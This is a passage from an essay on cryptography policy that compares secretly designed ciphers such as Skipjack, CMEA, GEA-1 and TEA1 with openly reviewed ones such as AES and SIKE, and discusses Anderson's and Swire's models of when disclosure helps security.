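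The panel first met on 21 June and dated its report 28 July. In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that they didn't have time for a full evaluation, which would have taken many person-years, so they mostly reviewed the NSA's own process. The agency told them that dozens of its evaluators had tried to break Skipjack, many of them for at least a year. The panel also ran statistical tests on a supercomputer at the NSA, some of them based on suggestions from Hellman, and Dorothy Denning examined the cipher's resistance to differential cryptanalysis. The panel followed Kerckhoffs's principle in assuming that an attacker would know the algorithm, and found "no significant risk" of a shortcut attack.

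The panel also estimated how long Skipjack would withstand brute force. Its key is 24 bits longer than DES's, so searching every key takes 2^24 times as much work. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, 24 halvings take 36 years, after which breaking Skipjack would cost as much as breaking DES did in 1993. The arithmetic is sound, but the panel used DES as its benchmark because nobody had yet shown that they could break it, and somebody had done so by 1998.

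The government declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues wrote a note with their first observations the next day, after several hours of analysis, as they mention in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR* (1998). Their strongest result came later, in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005). They looked for differences that can never occur and discarded every key that would produce one. If Skipjack had 31 rounds instead of 32, this would find the key in about 2^78 steps, four times faster than trying all 2^80 keys. With all 32 rounds, each pair of messages rules out far fewer keys, and the attack is slower than brute force.

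The panel had therefore been right about the cipher, but by a thin margin. Biham and colleagues also found that if they removed three of Skipjack's 320 XOR operations, they could break all 32 rounds in seconds on a personal computer. One reading is that the NSA knew exactly how strong the cipher had to be. According to the encyclopedia article *Impossible differential cryptanalysis*, Bruce Schneier guessed instead that the agency had not known about this type of attack. If he was right, the NSA was partly lucky. Either way, users did not know how thin the margin was until the design became public.

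A more damaging flaw had emerged four years earlier in the escrow scheme around the cipher. Jim Bidzos, whose company sold a competing encryption product, had complained to Gomes in 1993 that the panel would see only part of the system. The panel agreed that security depended on the whole system, but it left parts of the escrow system for a later report because they were still being designed.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found the flaw. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the NSA gave him samples of a card with a related chip and, to his surprise, agreed that he could publish whatever he learned. The LEAF was 128 bits long: 32 for the chip's serial number, 80 for the encrypted key and 16 for a checksum, a value that lets the receiver detect errors. The receiving chip could not check the serial number or the encrypted key, so it relied on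 the checksum. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, and Blaze found that about that many attempts would produce a false LEAF that other chips accepted. The user then got the full strength of Skipjack, while the government could not recover the key.

This undermined one reason for keeping the cipher secret. Brickell and colleagues had explained that publishing Skipjack would let people build devices that worked with Clipper chips but did not implement the LEAF properly. Blaze achieved much the same result through the chip's ordinary interface, without knowing how the cipher worked.

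NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* (1994) pointed out that the technique did not expose anyone's messages, and that by Blaze's own account a 28-minute delay made it impractical for phone calls. Both points were fair. NIST added that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a determined user could defeat the feature. If so, the closed review had found the weakness and the government had accepted it. But NIST said this only after the New York Times had covered Blaze's paper on its front page, so it is hard to tell how much the researchers knew beforehand.

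Blaze and Rose each worked for a company with a stake in the system, and each found a flaw that embarrassed its sponsors. Some AT&T executives were unhappy about Blaze's paper, but the managers of Bell Laboratories defended his right to publish, and the NSA had already agreed to it. Rose had no such permission. Blaze's paper could not force the government to repair Clipper, but it gave buyers another reason to avoid it. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed anyway, because it required expensive hardware and a large database of keys that would attract thieves.

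### SHA-0: a public design with a secret flaw

SHA-0 is the later name for the first version of the Secure Hash Algorithm, which the NSA designed and NIST adopted as a standard in May 1993. This hash function has no key. It turns a message of almost any length into a 160-bit digest, and people sign the digest instead of the whole message. This is safe only if nobody can find a collision, meaning two messages with the same digest, because a signature on one would also be valid for the other. For a sound 160-bit hash function, finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2^80 steps.

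Anyone could read SHA's design and look for flaws, but the NSA found one first. On 22 April 1994 NIST announced that the agency's researchers had discovered a "minor flaw" in their own formula during continuing evaluation. NIST did not describe the flaw, and said that people could keep using existing products until the correction took effect. By June the correction was circulating among outside cryptographers, and Schneier sent it to the cypherpunks list that month in *Thoughts on the NSA's correction to SHA* (1994). NIST's *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (1994) then officially published the correction and invited comments. The correction added a single operation, which shifts 32 bits one place to the left, but NIST did not explain why this helped. The corrected version, SHA-1, took effect on 2 October 1995, more than 17 months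 after the announcement (NIST, *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 180–1, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)*, 1995).

Outsiders now knew which line of the design was weak, but needed several years to work out why. Xiaoyun Wang found an attack in 1997. The following year, Chabaud and Joux published another in *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*. It takes about 2^61 steps, roughly half a million times fewer than trial and error. Chabaud and Joux were outside the NSA, but they were professionals at a French defence research centre.

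Their paper makes the purpose of the correction clear. SHA-0 begins by stretching 16 blocks of 32 bits into 80 blocks, and it handles each bit position separately, so Chabaud and Joux could study one position at a time. Each position has only 65,536 possible inputs, and they found 128 that met the basic conditions for an attack. The extra shift in SHA-1 mixes neighbouring positions, and their method then does no better than trial and error. They took this as strong evidence that the change had improved security. They could not confirm that the NSA had found the same attack, though they mention a report that the agency had found one faster than trial and error.

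"Minor" was a reasonable description of the practical danger in 1994, when 2^61 steps were far beyond most attackers. But SHA-0 was broken by the usual standard for a hash function, and users could not tell from the announcement how quickly they needed to switch. There was also a case for silence while the old version was still in force, because an explanation would have helped attackers. That reason no longer applied after October 1995, but in 1998 Chabaud and Joux still had no official explanation to cite.

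Joux found an actual collision in SHA-0 in August 2004, after about 80,000 hours of processor time. Biham, Chen and colleagues put the work at 2^51 steps in *Collisions of SHA-0 and reduced SHA-1*. By then SHA-0 was "long superseded" (NIST 2004), so the early correction had spared users a much more urgent change.

### What each feature costs

Keeping a design secret deprives its owner of free help from outsiders and its users of an independent estimate of how close the system is to failing. For Skipjack the loss was small, because the NSA could assign dozens of its own codebreakers to test it. Nothing in the public record suggests that the TIA had anything comparable for CMEA.

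When the owner picks the reviewers, it usually also decides what they examine and for how long. The members of the Skipjack panel were well qualified, and nobody has since published an attack that proves them wrong about the cipher. But they had about five weeks, and their report did not assess the escrow scheme, in which Blaze found a flaw.

Secret findings can make the owner's system stronger, as they did for DES and SHA-1. But the secrecy harms other designers who repeat a mistake and users who cannot judge how serious the mistake is.

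An owner that nobody can compel to fix a flaw may still fix it if that serves its interests. The government had good reason to correct SHA-0, since the Defense Department had approved the standard for signing some classified data. Fixing CMEA would be expensive for the phone companies. Secret findings and an owner free to ignore them are worse together than either is alone. Users of DES could encrypt three times and buyers could avoid Clipper because they had heard the criticism, but CMEA's users could do nothing about a flaw that only Rose and a few others knew of.

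These cases also show that experts working behind closed doors have sometimes been well ahead of the public, by about 16 years on differential cryptanalysis and at least three years on SHA-0. But the NSA was involved both times, and few organisations employ so many codebreakers. Even the NSA released SHA-0 with a flaw and found it only after the standard was in force.

| System | Was the design secret? | Did the owner pick the reviewers? | Were the findings secret? | Was the owner free to ignore outsiders? |
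|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMEA | Yes, until the leak | Yes | Yes, in Rose's case | Yes |
| DES | No, but the design criteria were | No, anyone could study the algorithm | Those of IBM and the NSA were; outsiders' were not | Yes on key length, though users could encrypt three times |
| Skipjack | Yes, until June 1998 | Yes, for the 1993 panel | The panel's verdict was public, the technical details were not | Largely, though buyers could refuse the chip |
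| SHA-0 | No | No, anyone could study it | The flaw's existence was public, its nature was not | Not tested, because the NSA found the flaw itself |

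## How other secret ciphers fared, and how open ones did

By 1997, outsiders had broken three of the four secret algorithms in the TIA's standard. Wagner and colleagues saw this record as a strong argument against closed-door design, and did not think CMEA was simply an unlucky case. But it may have been, since four algorithms from one committee, all subject to the same export rules, are a small and unrepresentative sample. Outsiders have since obtained secret ciphers from other organisations, and some public designs have also failed.

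### The rest of the American phone standard

Besides CMEA, the broken algorithms were ORYX, a cipher for data, and the mask for speech. The mask is weak evidence about what closed reviewers miss, because the committee kept it after critics had publicly explained its flaw.

ORYX is better evidence. Its key is the starting contents of three 32-bit registers, so in principle it has 96 bits. The phones' method of generating keys reduced this to 32 bits for export. Wagner, Simpson and colleagues set that limit aside in *Cryptanalysis of ORYX* (1999), because the designers apparently meant the cipher to be strong with a better source of keys. They recovered all 96 bits with at most 2^16 (65,536) guesses from 25 to 27 bytes of known plaintext. With 27 bytes, they succeeded in all of a thousand trials. As with CMEA, an attacker can guess a small part of the secret and check it before guessing the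 rest.

Export rules explain the drop from 96 bits to 32, but not why the cipher took only 2^16 guesses to break, 65,536 times fewer than even the export version should have needed. This makes it more likely that the TIA's reviewers also missed flaws in CMEA, rather than letting them through on purpose.

According to Gauravaram and Millan (2004), in *Improved Attack on the Cellular Authentication and Voice Encryption Algorithm*, people in the industry had known for some time that the fourth algorithm, CAVE, had weaknesses, but nobody published an attack until Millan did in 1998. CAVE is a hash function that turns a phone's secret key and some other values into a 128-bit result, and nobody should be able to work backwards from that result. Millan needed 2^11 to 2^13 runs of the algorithm, depending on the version, to find an input that gave a particular result. But few of those inputs have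 the format that the phone system requires, and finding one that did took at least 2^91 runs. The 2004 attack finds every valid input in about 2^72 runs. Millan and Gauravaram (2004), in *Cryptanalysis of the cellular authentication and voice encryption algorithm*, also concluded that CAVE was insecure as a hash function however many rounds it had.

By the usual academic standard, that makes four broken out of four. But CAVE did not fail as CMEA did, because the 2004 attack was not a practical way to clone phones. The secret key that a phone feeds into CAVE has only 64 bits, so an attacker who knows the result and the other inputs can try every key in 2^64 runs, which is 1/256 of the work the 2004 attack takes. The attack is still a sign of poor design.

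### GSM phones and MIFARE cards

The European phone system GSM also relied on secret algorithms. Its original speech cipher, A5/1, dates from 1988 or 1989, according to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) *Report on the specification and evaluation of the GSM cipher algorithm A5/2* (1996). Much of the design leaked in 1994, and in 1997 Jovan Golić published an attack that took about 2^40 steps, rather than the 2^64 implied by the key length. Marc Briceno recovered the exact design from a phone in 1999. A year later Alex Biryukov, Adi Shamir and David Wagner showed that an ordinary PC could find a key in about a second, given two minutes of known conversation and a large computation done in advance.

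GSM phones prove their identity with a secret 128-bit key on the SIM card. Each operator could choose its own algorithm for this, but many used COMP128, an example supplied by the operators' association. A partial description leaked in 1997. In 1998 Briceno, Ian Goldberg and Wagner worked out the rest and showed that a card's answers to about 2^17 (131,072) chosen challenges would reveal its key, which would let a thief clone the card. COMP128 mixed its input poorly, so small changes to the input did not spread far enough through the output.

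COMP128 had a second weakness, which looks deliberate. It generated the 64-bit keys for the speech cipher and always set the last ten bits of each key to zero, which made a brute-force search 1,024 times faster. A design error might make some keys more likely than others, but it is hard to see how one could produce ten zeros in the same place every time.

Secret ciphers have also failed outside the phone industry. Philips, whose chip business later became NXP, introduced the MIFARE Classic smart card in 1994, and transport companies and employers bought more than a billion for tickets and door passes. The card's cipher, Crypto-1, has a 48-bit key. In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz announced that they had worked out much of the design by photographing the chip under a microscope. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands recovered the whole cipher in 2008 and could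 extract a key in less than a second on ordinary hardware. NXP asked a Dutch court to stop them from publishing, and the court refused.

Crypto-1's 48-bit key was a choice, perhaps made to keep the chip cheap, and that alone would have left the card open to a determined brute-force search. But nobody would have intended the cipher to be breakable in under a second. Like ORYX, Crypto-1 was far weaker than even its modest key length implied.

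### Ciphers that their designers weakened on purpose

Other ciphers were weak because governments would not let companies export strong ones. ETSI's Security Algorithms Group of Experts (SAGE) was a closed group of cryptographers with appointed members. It designed A5/2 between November 1992 and March 1993 for countries where export controls ruled out A5/1.

According to ETSI, two organisations designed the cipher and five evaluated it in a closed review budgeted at 9.25 person-months. The evaluators ran 18 statistical tests. An early version failed a test, so the designers changed a parameter, and the revised version passed. In their mathematical analysis, the evaluators found no basis for a practical eavesdropping attack. ETSI published that conclusion but kept the evaluation within SAGE.

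Goldberg and Wagner broke A5/2 in August 1999, the same month that outsiders recovered its design. They found it so weak that cheap equipment could probably break it during a call. SAGE's members had cleared the cipher with six national authorities, so they presumably knew that it could not be very strong. Even so, ETSI's published conclusion is hard to reconcile with a cipher that was broken within weeks. The evaluators may have missed the attack, or known about it and approved a misleading summary. A5/2 could therefore be a case of deliberate weakening, failed review or both.

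GEA-1 is a clearer case. SAGE designed it in 1998 for GPRS, the service that gave many people their first mobile Internet connection. In its *Report on the specification, evaluation and usage of the GSM GPRS Encryption* (1998), ETSI lists exportability among the design criteria and asks for as much strength as that would allow. The evaluation had a budget of about 150 person-days. SAGE concluded that GEA-1 gave "an adequate level of security" for its purpose, and again kept the full evaluation to itself.

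Nohl and Luca Melette worked out part of the design in 2011 and broke the cipher live on stage in under 15 minutes, but they did not publish the details. Ten years later, Beierle, Derbez and colleagues got the specification from an anonymous source and published the first full public analysis, *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021). GEA-1 has a 64-bit key and three registers. Two of the registers hold 64 bits between them, but the way the cipher fills them allows only 2^40 starting states instead of nearly 2^64. An attacker can therefore recover the key in about 2^40 steps, 17 million times fewer than brute force should take.

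Beierle and colleagues tested whether this could have happened by accident by redesigning the two registers at random a million times, and no design came close to so large a loss. ETSI then admitted the cipher contained a weakness and said export rules had not allowed anything stronger (Techdirt's *Researchers* (2021)). The 40-bit figure may have come from France, which in 1998 relaxed its controls on ciphers that took no more than 2^40 trials to search. But the same decree separately exempted ordinary mobile phones, so the source of the limit is uncertain.

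SAGE's designers had more freedom with the next version, GEA-2, because export rules had eased. Beierle and colleagues found no comparable sign of deliberate weakening in it, but still broke it with work equal to about 2^45 runs of the cipher, far less than the 2^64 its key length implied. That attack is much harder to use because it needs 1,600 bytes of known data and would have taken about four months on the researchers' hardware.

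Weak ciphers can also outlast the rules that produced them. ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but Beierle and colleagues tested six models from 2016 to 2018 and all six still supported it. An attacker with a fake base station could use that support to recover the key to an earlier session, even one protected by a stronger cipher. The industry added a check for GEA-1 to its phone certification in 2021, and ETSI decided that future phones should not support GEA-2 either, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists*.

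The most recent case is TETRA, a radio system for police forces, armies and operators of railways, pipelines and power grids. ETSI developed it in the 1990s. *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023), by the Dutch security consultancy Midnight Blue, describes its approach as "public standard, secret crypto". Midnight Blue's researchers bought a Motorola radio online and extracted the ciphers. They found that one of them, TEA1, reduces its advertised 80-bit key to 32 bits, which let them find a key in less than a minute on a standard laptop.

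Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, explained the reason in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. If the key had 80 bits of real strength, he said, "it wouldn't be exportable". He said even the TETRA committee had not known about the reduction until SAGE delivered the cipher. Manufacturers learned of it under a non-disclosure agreement, but ETSI did not tell the public because, Murgatroyd said, the algorithms were private.

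He also thought 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. This is hard to accept, because a desktop computer in 1997 could carry out the 2^32 steps that the main attack on CMEA sometimes needed.

ETSI (2023) rejected the word "backdoor", saying that export regulations determined the strength of the encryption. According to Dark Reading, Wouter Bokslag, one of the researchers, replied that deliberately weakening a cipher without telling the public seems like the definition of a backdoor. Either way, people who ran pipelines and railways could not judge their own risk. Murgatroyd said customers were responsible for making sure that TETRA was secure enough for them, but agreed that this was difficult with a private algorithm.

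GEA-1 and TEA1 are much better evidence of what an owner can keep from its users than of what closed reviewers miss, because SAGE got roughly the strength it was aiming for. In both cases, insiders knew for more than 20 years that the cipher was weaker than its key length implied, while the people who depended on it did not.

### Ciphers that anyone could study

The best-known open cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which came out of a public competition to replace DES. In 1998 NIST published 15 candidates and invited everyone to attack them. Cryptographers in the audience found an attack on one, Deutsche Telekom's Magenta, while its designers were still presenting it. In 2000 NIST picked a cipher by Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and it became the standard in 2001.

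AES now protects much of the world's Internet traffic, and nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger found a way to recover a 128-bit key in about 2^126 steps instead of 2^128. This is technically a break, but 2^126 steps are still far more than anyone can carry out.

Another public design, SIKE, failed as badly as CMEA. It was a method for two parties to agree on a secret key, designed to resist even quantum computers. David Jao and Luca De Feo published the underlying scheme in 2011, and a larger team entered SIKE in a new NIST competition in 2017. It passed three rounds of review, and NIST advanced it to a fourth in July 2022. Within a month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that broke its smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core. That version was supposed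 to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key. The attack relied on a theorem from 1997, so experts could have found it at any time in the 11 years since the scheme was published.

The break of SIKE did far less harm than it might have, because SIKE was still only a candidate. Google and Cloudflare had tried it on real Internet traffic in 2019, but they combined it with a conventional method so that breaking SIKE alone would not expose the traffic.

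Other open designs have failed after people came to rely on them. Ron Rivest published the hash function MD5 in 1992, and Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found collisions in 2004. In 2012 investigators discovered that spies had used an MD5 collision to pass off malware called Flame as genuine Microsoft software. The weakness had been public for eight years, but publication had not been enough to get MD5 out of every product.

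Publishing a design also achieves little if nobody studies it. The TETRA protocol, unlike its ciphers, was public from the start, yet Midnight Blue found a serious flaw in it that could let an attacker decrypt messages whichever cipher a radio used. Murgatroyd acknowledged that ETSI had not known about the flaws in the protocol. The secrecy of the ciphers may have discouraged researchers from studying the protocol, since a radio system is hard to test when part of it is secret.

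The table sets these cases side by side. Intended strength is what the key length implied, except where the designers had a lower target.

| System | Designed | Design became public | First serious public break | Intended strength | Actual strength | Weakened on purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMEA | By 1992 | 1996–97 | 1997 | 2^64 | 2^24 to 2^32 | Probably not to this extent |
| ORYX | By 1995 | By 1998 | 1997 | 2^96, or 2^32 for export | 2^16 | Partly |
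| CAVE | By 1992 | 1996–97 | 1998 | 2^128 as a hash function | About 2^72 for valid inputs | No sign of it |
| A5/1 | 1988–89 | Partly in 1994, fully in 1999 | 1997 | 2^64 | About 2^40 in 1997; seconds on a PC by 2000, after preparation | The keys were, by ten bits |
| COMP128 | About 1990 | 1997–98 | 1998 | 2^128 | About 2^17 challenges | Not in this respect |
| A5/2 | 1992–93 | 1999 | 1999 | 2^64 by key length; real target unpublished | Probably breakable in real time | Yes, though perhaps not to this extent |
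| Crypto-1 | By 1994 | 2007–08 | 2008 | 2^48 | Less than a second on a PC | No sign of it |
| TEA1 | 1990s | 2023 | 2023 | 2^80 by key length; 2^32 by design | 2^32 | Yes |
| GEA-1 | 1998 | Partly in 2011, fully in 2021 | 2011 on stage, 2021 in print | 2^64 by key length; 2^40 by design | 2^40 | Yes |
| AES (open) | 1998 | 1998 | None | 2^128 | About 2^126 | No |
| SIKE (open) | 2011–17 | 2011–17 | 2022 | About 2^128 | About an hour on one core | No |

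Outsiders broke A5/2, COMP128 and Crypto-1 within months of getting the full design, while SIKE's underlying scheme was public for 11 years before anyone broke it. This suggests that the flaws in the secret ciphers were easier to find. But the true difference in time is smaller, because people who extract a secret design often don't announce it until they have found a flaw.

### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

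Nobody outside the organisations that own secret ciphers knows how many there have been, so counting the rows in the table doesn't give a failure rate or show that nearly all secret ciphers fail. Governments and companies have used ciphers that no outsider has ever seen, and some of them may be excellent.

The ciphers in the table are not a random sample. Somebody had to leak each secret design or spend months extracting it, and people are more likely to do that for a cipher they already suspect is weak. Very few people do this work. Wagner helped break CMEA, ORYX, COMP128 and A5/2, and Nohl worked on Crypto-1 and GEA-1, so the record partly reflects what a few researchers found interesting.

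Publication adds a further bias, because a researcher who breaks a widely used cipher gets a paper and perhaps a newspaper story, while one who tries for a year and fails usually gets neither. The same is true of open ciphers, but selection can also make them look stronger as a group. AES won a contest against 14 rivals, and cryptographers have broken or ignored many other public proposals. Comparing AES with CMEA therefore means comparing one of the best open designs with one of the worst closed ones.

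Ciphers that became public in batches are better evidence, because nobody picked out the weak ones. All four of the TIA's algorithms fell short in some way. TETRA's did better. The researchers found the shortened key in TEA1 and a suspicious-looking component in TEA3, but they did not report a break of TEA2, the version for European police forces. British government cryptographers told Murgatroyd that the component in TEA3 did no harm. A sceptic might doubt their assurance, but Gregor Leander, one of the cryptographers who had exposed GEA-1, also examined the component for Zero Day. He thought it very poorly done but could not find a way to exploit it.

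Skipjack held up after its release too, so a closed review can approve a sound cipher. The quality of the team and its effort probably matter a great deal. SAGE budgeted less than one person-year for each of its evaluations of A5/2 and GEA-1, a small fraction of the effort the NSA put into Skipjack. Outsiders have also had much less time to study TETRA's stronger ciphers than to study Skipjack or AES.

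### The standards bodies change their policy

The phone industry began to move away from secret ciphers soon after the breaks of the late 1990s. 3GPP, the partnership that writes standards for newer mobile networks, compared open and secret algorithms in *Criteria for cryptographic algorithm design process* (1999). Its security group accepted that secrecy "gives an extra layer of protection", but thought GSM had shown how hard it was to keep a cipher secret once it was in so many devices. The group expected users to trust an open algorithm more, and warned that a flaw in a secret one would seriously damage trust if it came out. It also noted, as a drawback of openness, that researchers might publish attacks of purely theoretical interest. By then TR-45, the TIA group behind CMEA, was asking for proposals with open algorithms.

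TETRA took much longer to change. ETSI introduced three new ciphers, TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7, in 2022 and kept them secret as well. In 2023 Murgatroyd told Zero Day that governments had strongly recommended the secrecy. He agreed that ETSI could publish the ciphers on its own authority, but when the interviewer asked why it didn't, he said "I don't know".

After security experts, customers and some of its own members objected, ETSI put the matter to a vote that October, Zero Day's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms* reports. About 30 member organisations reached full consensus that all seven ciphers should be public. In a statement that November, ETSI (2023) said that secrecy had been common practice when it designed the original ciphers in the early 1990s, and that governments and operators of critical infrastructure now widely relied on public ones such as AES. That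 explains why TEA1 was secret, but not why ciphers ETSI had introduced only a year earlier were. ETSI also said that public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before a cipher is widely used, which is much the same argument Wagner, Schneier and Kelsey had made about CMEA 26 years before.

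## Why outside attackers find different flaws

Outsiders might find flaws that insiders missed because there are more outsiders, or because they don't share the designers' assumptions, gain more from finding flaws, or have more time. An owner can hire more reviewers, pay them by results or give them longer without opening the review to the public. Finding reviewers who don't share the designers' assumptions is harder, because the owner may not know whose view is missing.

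Bruce Schneier has said that anyone, from a clueless amateur to the best cryptographer, can create an algorithm that they cannot break themselves, but that it is hard to create one that nobody else can break, even after years of analysis. He notes in *Schneier's Law* that the idea is older. In 1864 Charles Babbage observed that everyone who knows a little about deciphering is convinced they can construct a cipher nobody else can solve. Schneier complains that people then treat their own failure to break a cipher as evidence that it is secure.

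The remark fits all four explanations. A designer testing his own cipher works alone, relies on the same assumptions he used to design it, would rather not find a flaw, and stops at the deadline. To separate the explanations, we need cases where one of these conditions changes and the others mostly don't.

### Telling the explanations apart

The number of testers can make a difference. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson points out in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that dozens of people may test a commercial program inside the company, while tens of thousands test it outside before the full release. If the outsiders have no access to the source code and find flaws 100 times more slowly, 20,000 of them still do the work of 200 insiders. But if only numbers matter, a second inside team should find about as many new flaws as an outside team of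 the same size.

Most users are not looking for flaws. When Anderson wrote in 2005, Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as Linux, its open-source rival, yet each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. If more users meant more testing, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. The number of people involved doesn't explain the breaking of CMEA either, since three people broke it, and Rose had apparently broken it earlier on his own.

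A good way to test the second explanation, that outsiders make different assumptions, is to give a system to a new tester after the first has stopped finding flaws. If the new tester quickly finds several, the first was probably looking in the wrong places. Anderson describes this as a well-known pattern in software testing. The explanation also fits CMEA's reused CaveTable, which an outsider had no reason to assume was safe. But Rose, who worked for a phone company, also found a serious flaw, so being outside the design team may matter more than being outside the industry.

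Testing the effect of rewards means changing what people gain from breaking a system without changing the system itself. Something close to this happened in the early 1990s, when Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*. Students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they put considerable effort into breaking the encryption. Anderson also says that evaluators paid by a vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the competitors and glory-seeking students who attack the product after release. This comparison isolates the effect of rewards less well, because the later attackers may also be more numerous and have more time. But the incentives clearly differ, since the vendor's evaluators are normally paid whether or not the product breaks.

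If time is the explanation, the original team should find more flaws by continuing to look, as the NSA did with SHA-0. *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* (Schneier, 1999) gives an example of stopping too soon. A client with no cryptographic training asked Schneier's company to test his cipher. The company broke the first version in a day, the second in two days, and then the third. The fourth survived the 40 hours in the contract, and the client was happy.

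Schneier thought the client was in a way worse off than before. The client's cipher no longer had obvious flaws, so another expert might look at it for a few days and find nothing. The client also now had a written analysis to show buyers, though it established only that one team had failed to break the cipher in 40 hours.

Flaws can go unnoticed for years in a widely used system if few people look for them. Banks used special processors to protect cash machine PINs for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more.

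For CMEA, different assumptions and better rewards seem the most likely of the four explanations. The outsiders were few and needed only months, but they could publish a break, while the committee's members mainly needed to finish the standard. However, if no experienced codebreaker examined the final design, hiring one might have been enough to find the flaw.

### Anderson's model of open and closed systems

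Even if outsiders find more flaws, opening a system also helps people who want to exploit them. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson concluded from a mathematical model that, under ideal conditions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

The model starts with a large program that contains many flaws. Each random test has a small chance, Eᵢ, of triggering flaw number i, and the developer fixes every flaw that appears. The chance that flaw i is still there after t tests is about e^(−Eᵢt), which shrinks quickly if the flaw is easy to trigger. To get the overall failure rate, we add up the contributions of all the flaws that may remain:

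E(t) = Σ Eᵢ e^(−Eᵢt) ≈ K/t

Testing removes the easy flaws and leaves the rare ones, so the total failure rate falls much more slowly than the chance of any one easy flaw surviving. After 1,000 tests, a flaw that shows up in one test in ten is almost certainly gone, while one that shows up once in a million tests is almost certainly still there but hardly ever causes a failure. Most failures come from flaws between these extremes, which show up in roughly one test in a thousand. If each tenfold range of rarity contains about the same number of flaws, the total failure rate after t tests is K/t, where K is a constant that depends on the quality of the original code. Twice as much testing therefore halves the failure rate.

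Suppose secrecy makes every flaw λ times harder to find, with λ = 5, and the system undergoes 10,000 tests. If the system is open, its failure rate under attack is K/10,000. If it is closed to both testers and attackers, the 10,000 tests find only as many flaws as 2,000 open tests would, so more flaws remain. Somebody with full access would then see a failure rate of K/2,000. But the attackers lack that access and find flaws at a fifth of the speed, so the two effects of secrecy cancel out and the rate is again K/10,000.

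The effects don't cancel if the testers can see the design and the attackers can't. The failure rate is then K/(λt), which is the best case for closed review. If the design leaks, as CMEA's did within five years, the rate rises back to K/t.

Anderson lists four assumptions behind the result: there are enough flaws for statistics to work, the flaws are independent, testers find them at random, and the developer fixes them immediately. A cipher fits these assumptions poorly because it is small and a single flaw can ruin it. Anderson intended the result for large, complex systems and did not claim that open and closed systems are equally secure in practice. He wanted people to look for the conditions that make one more secure than the other.

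Slow repairs are one such condition. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe software the eighth time somebody reported them. He also recalls giving a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and says the vendor spent all nine months arguing about which department was to blame. Openness helps defenders because the threat of publication gives a vendor a reason to act. Programmers may also write more carefully if they expect others to read their code, which would lower K.

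Other conditions favour secrecy. A vendor that opens its code to testers will receive more reports early on and must pay staff to deal with them. Openness may also let an attacker concentrate on one neglected component while the volunteers who might have defended it work on whatever interests them.

Attackers have a further advantage that doesn't depend on openness. Suppose a system has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker needs only one, which will take about 1,000 hours to find. A defender who spends a million hours, a thousand times as long, will find about 1,000 flaws but has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the attacker's. The extra effort barely helps, whatever kind of review the defender uses.

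More recently, Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, dropped the assumption that secrecy holds back all testers equally. In their model, malicious and well-meaning hackers have the same range of skills, but the malicious ones usually gain more from finding a flaw. Closed systems are harder to examine, so well-meaning hackers tend to choose open ones, while malicious hackers are more willing to make the extra effort. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a closed system is more likely than an open one to have its flaws found first by someone who will exploit them.

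The proof requires that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems for free, and it does not directly cover the case where everybody has to pay something. The authors also know of no rigorous empirical study of the question, partly because nobody can observe how a closed system would have fared if it had been open. CMEA doesn't settle the question, because a criminal who had broken the cipher before well-meaning outsiders announced their break would have kept quiet.

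### Swire on when disclosure helps

Computer experts say there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief privacy adviser, wanted to reconcile the two in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He considers separately how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases.

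| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the information is already easy to get | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: weigh the two effects |

How much disclosure helps attackers depends largely on whether they can try again. Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives or watches will walk around it next time and can tell others where it is. The defender can restore the surprise only by digging new pits. By contrast, trespassers may pass a hidden camera many times without learning that it exists.

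Keeping a cipher secret delays attackers, but it does not stop them from learning with each attempt. They can study a phone at home for as long as they like, try an attack thousands of times at little cost, and share what they learn.

Disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many independent users, the owner cannot warn only the friendly ones, and nobody can order every user to install a fix. An army can give such an order, so it gains less from telling the public. Swire also doubts that disclosure always works as open-source advocates expect. It may give attackers real help, it may not lead to a better design, and any improvements may not reach other users.

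By these standards, the best time to publish CMEA was before the committee adopted it. Outsiders could have improved the cipher, and attackers would have had no phones to attack. Publication in 1997 still warned users and put pressure on the industry, but it helped defenders less and attackers more than it would have earlier, because people had already bought phones that nobody could easily fix.

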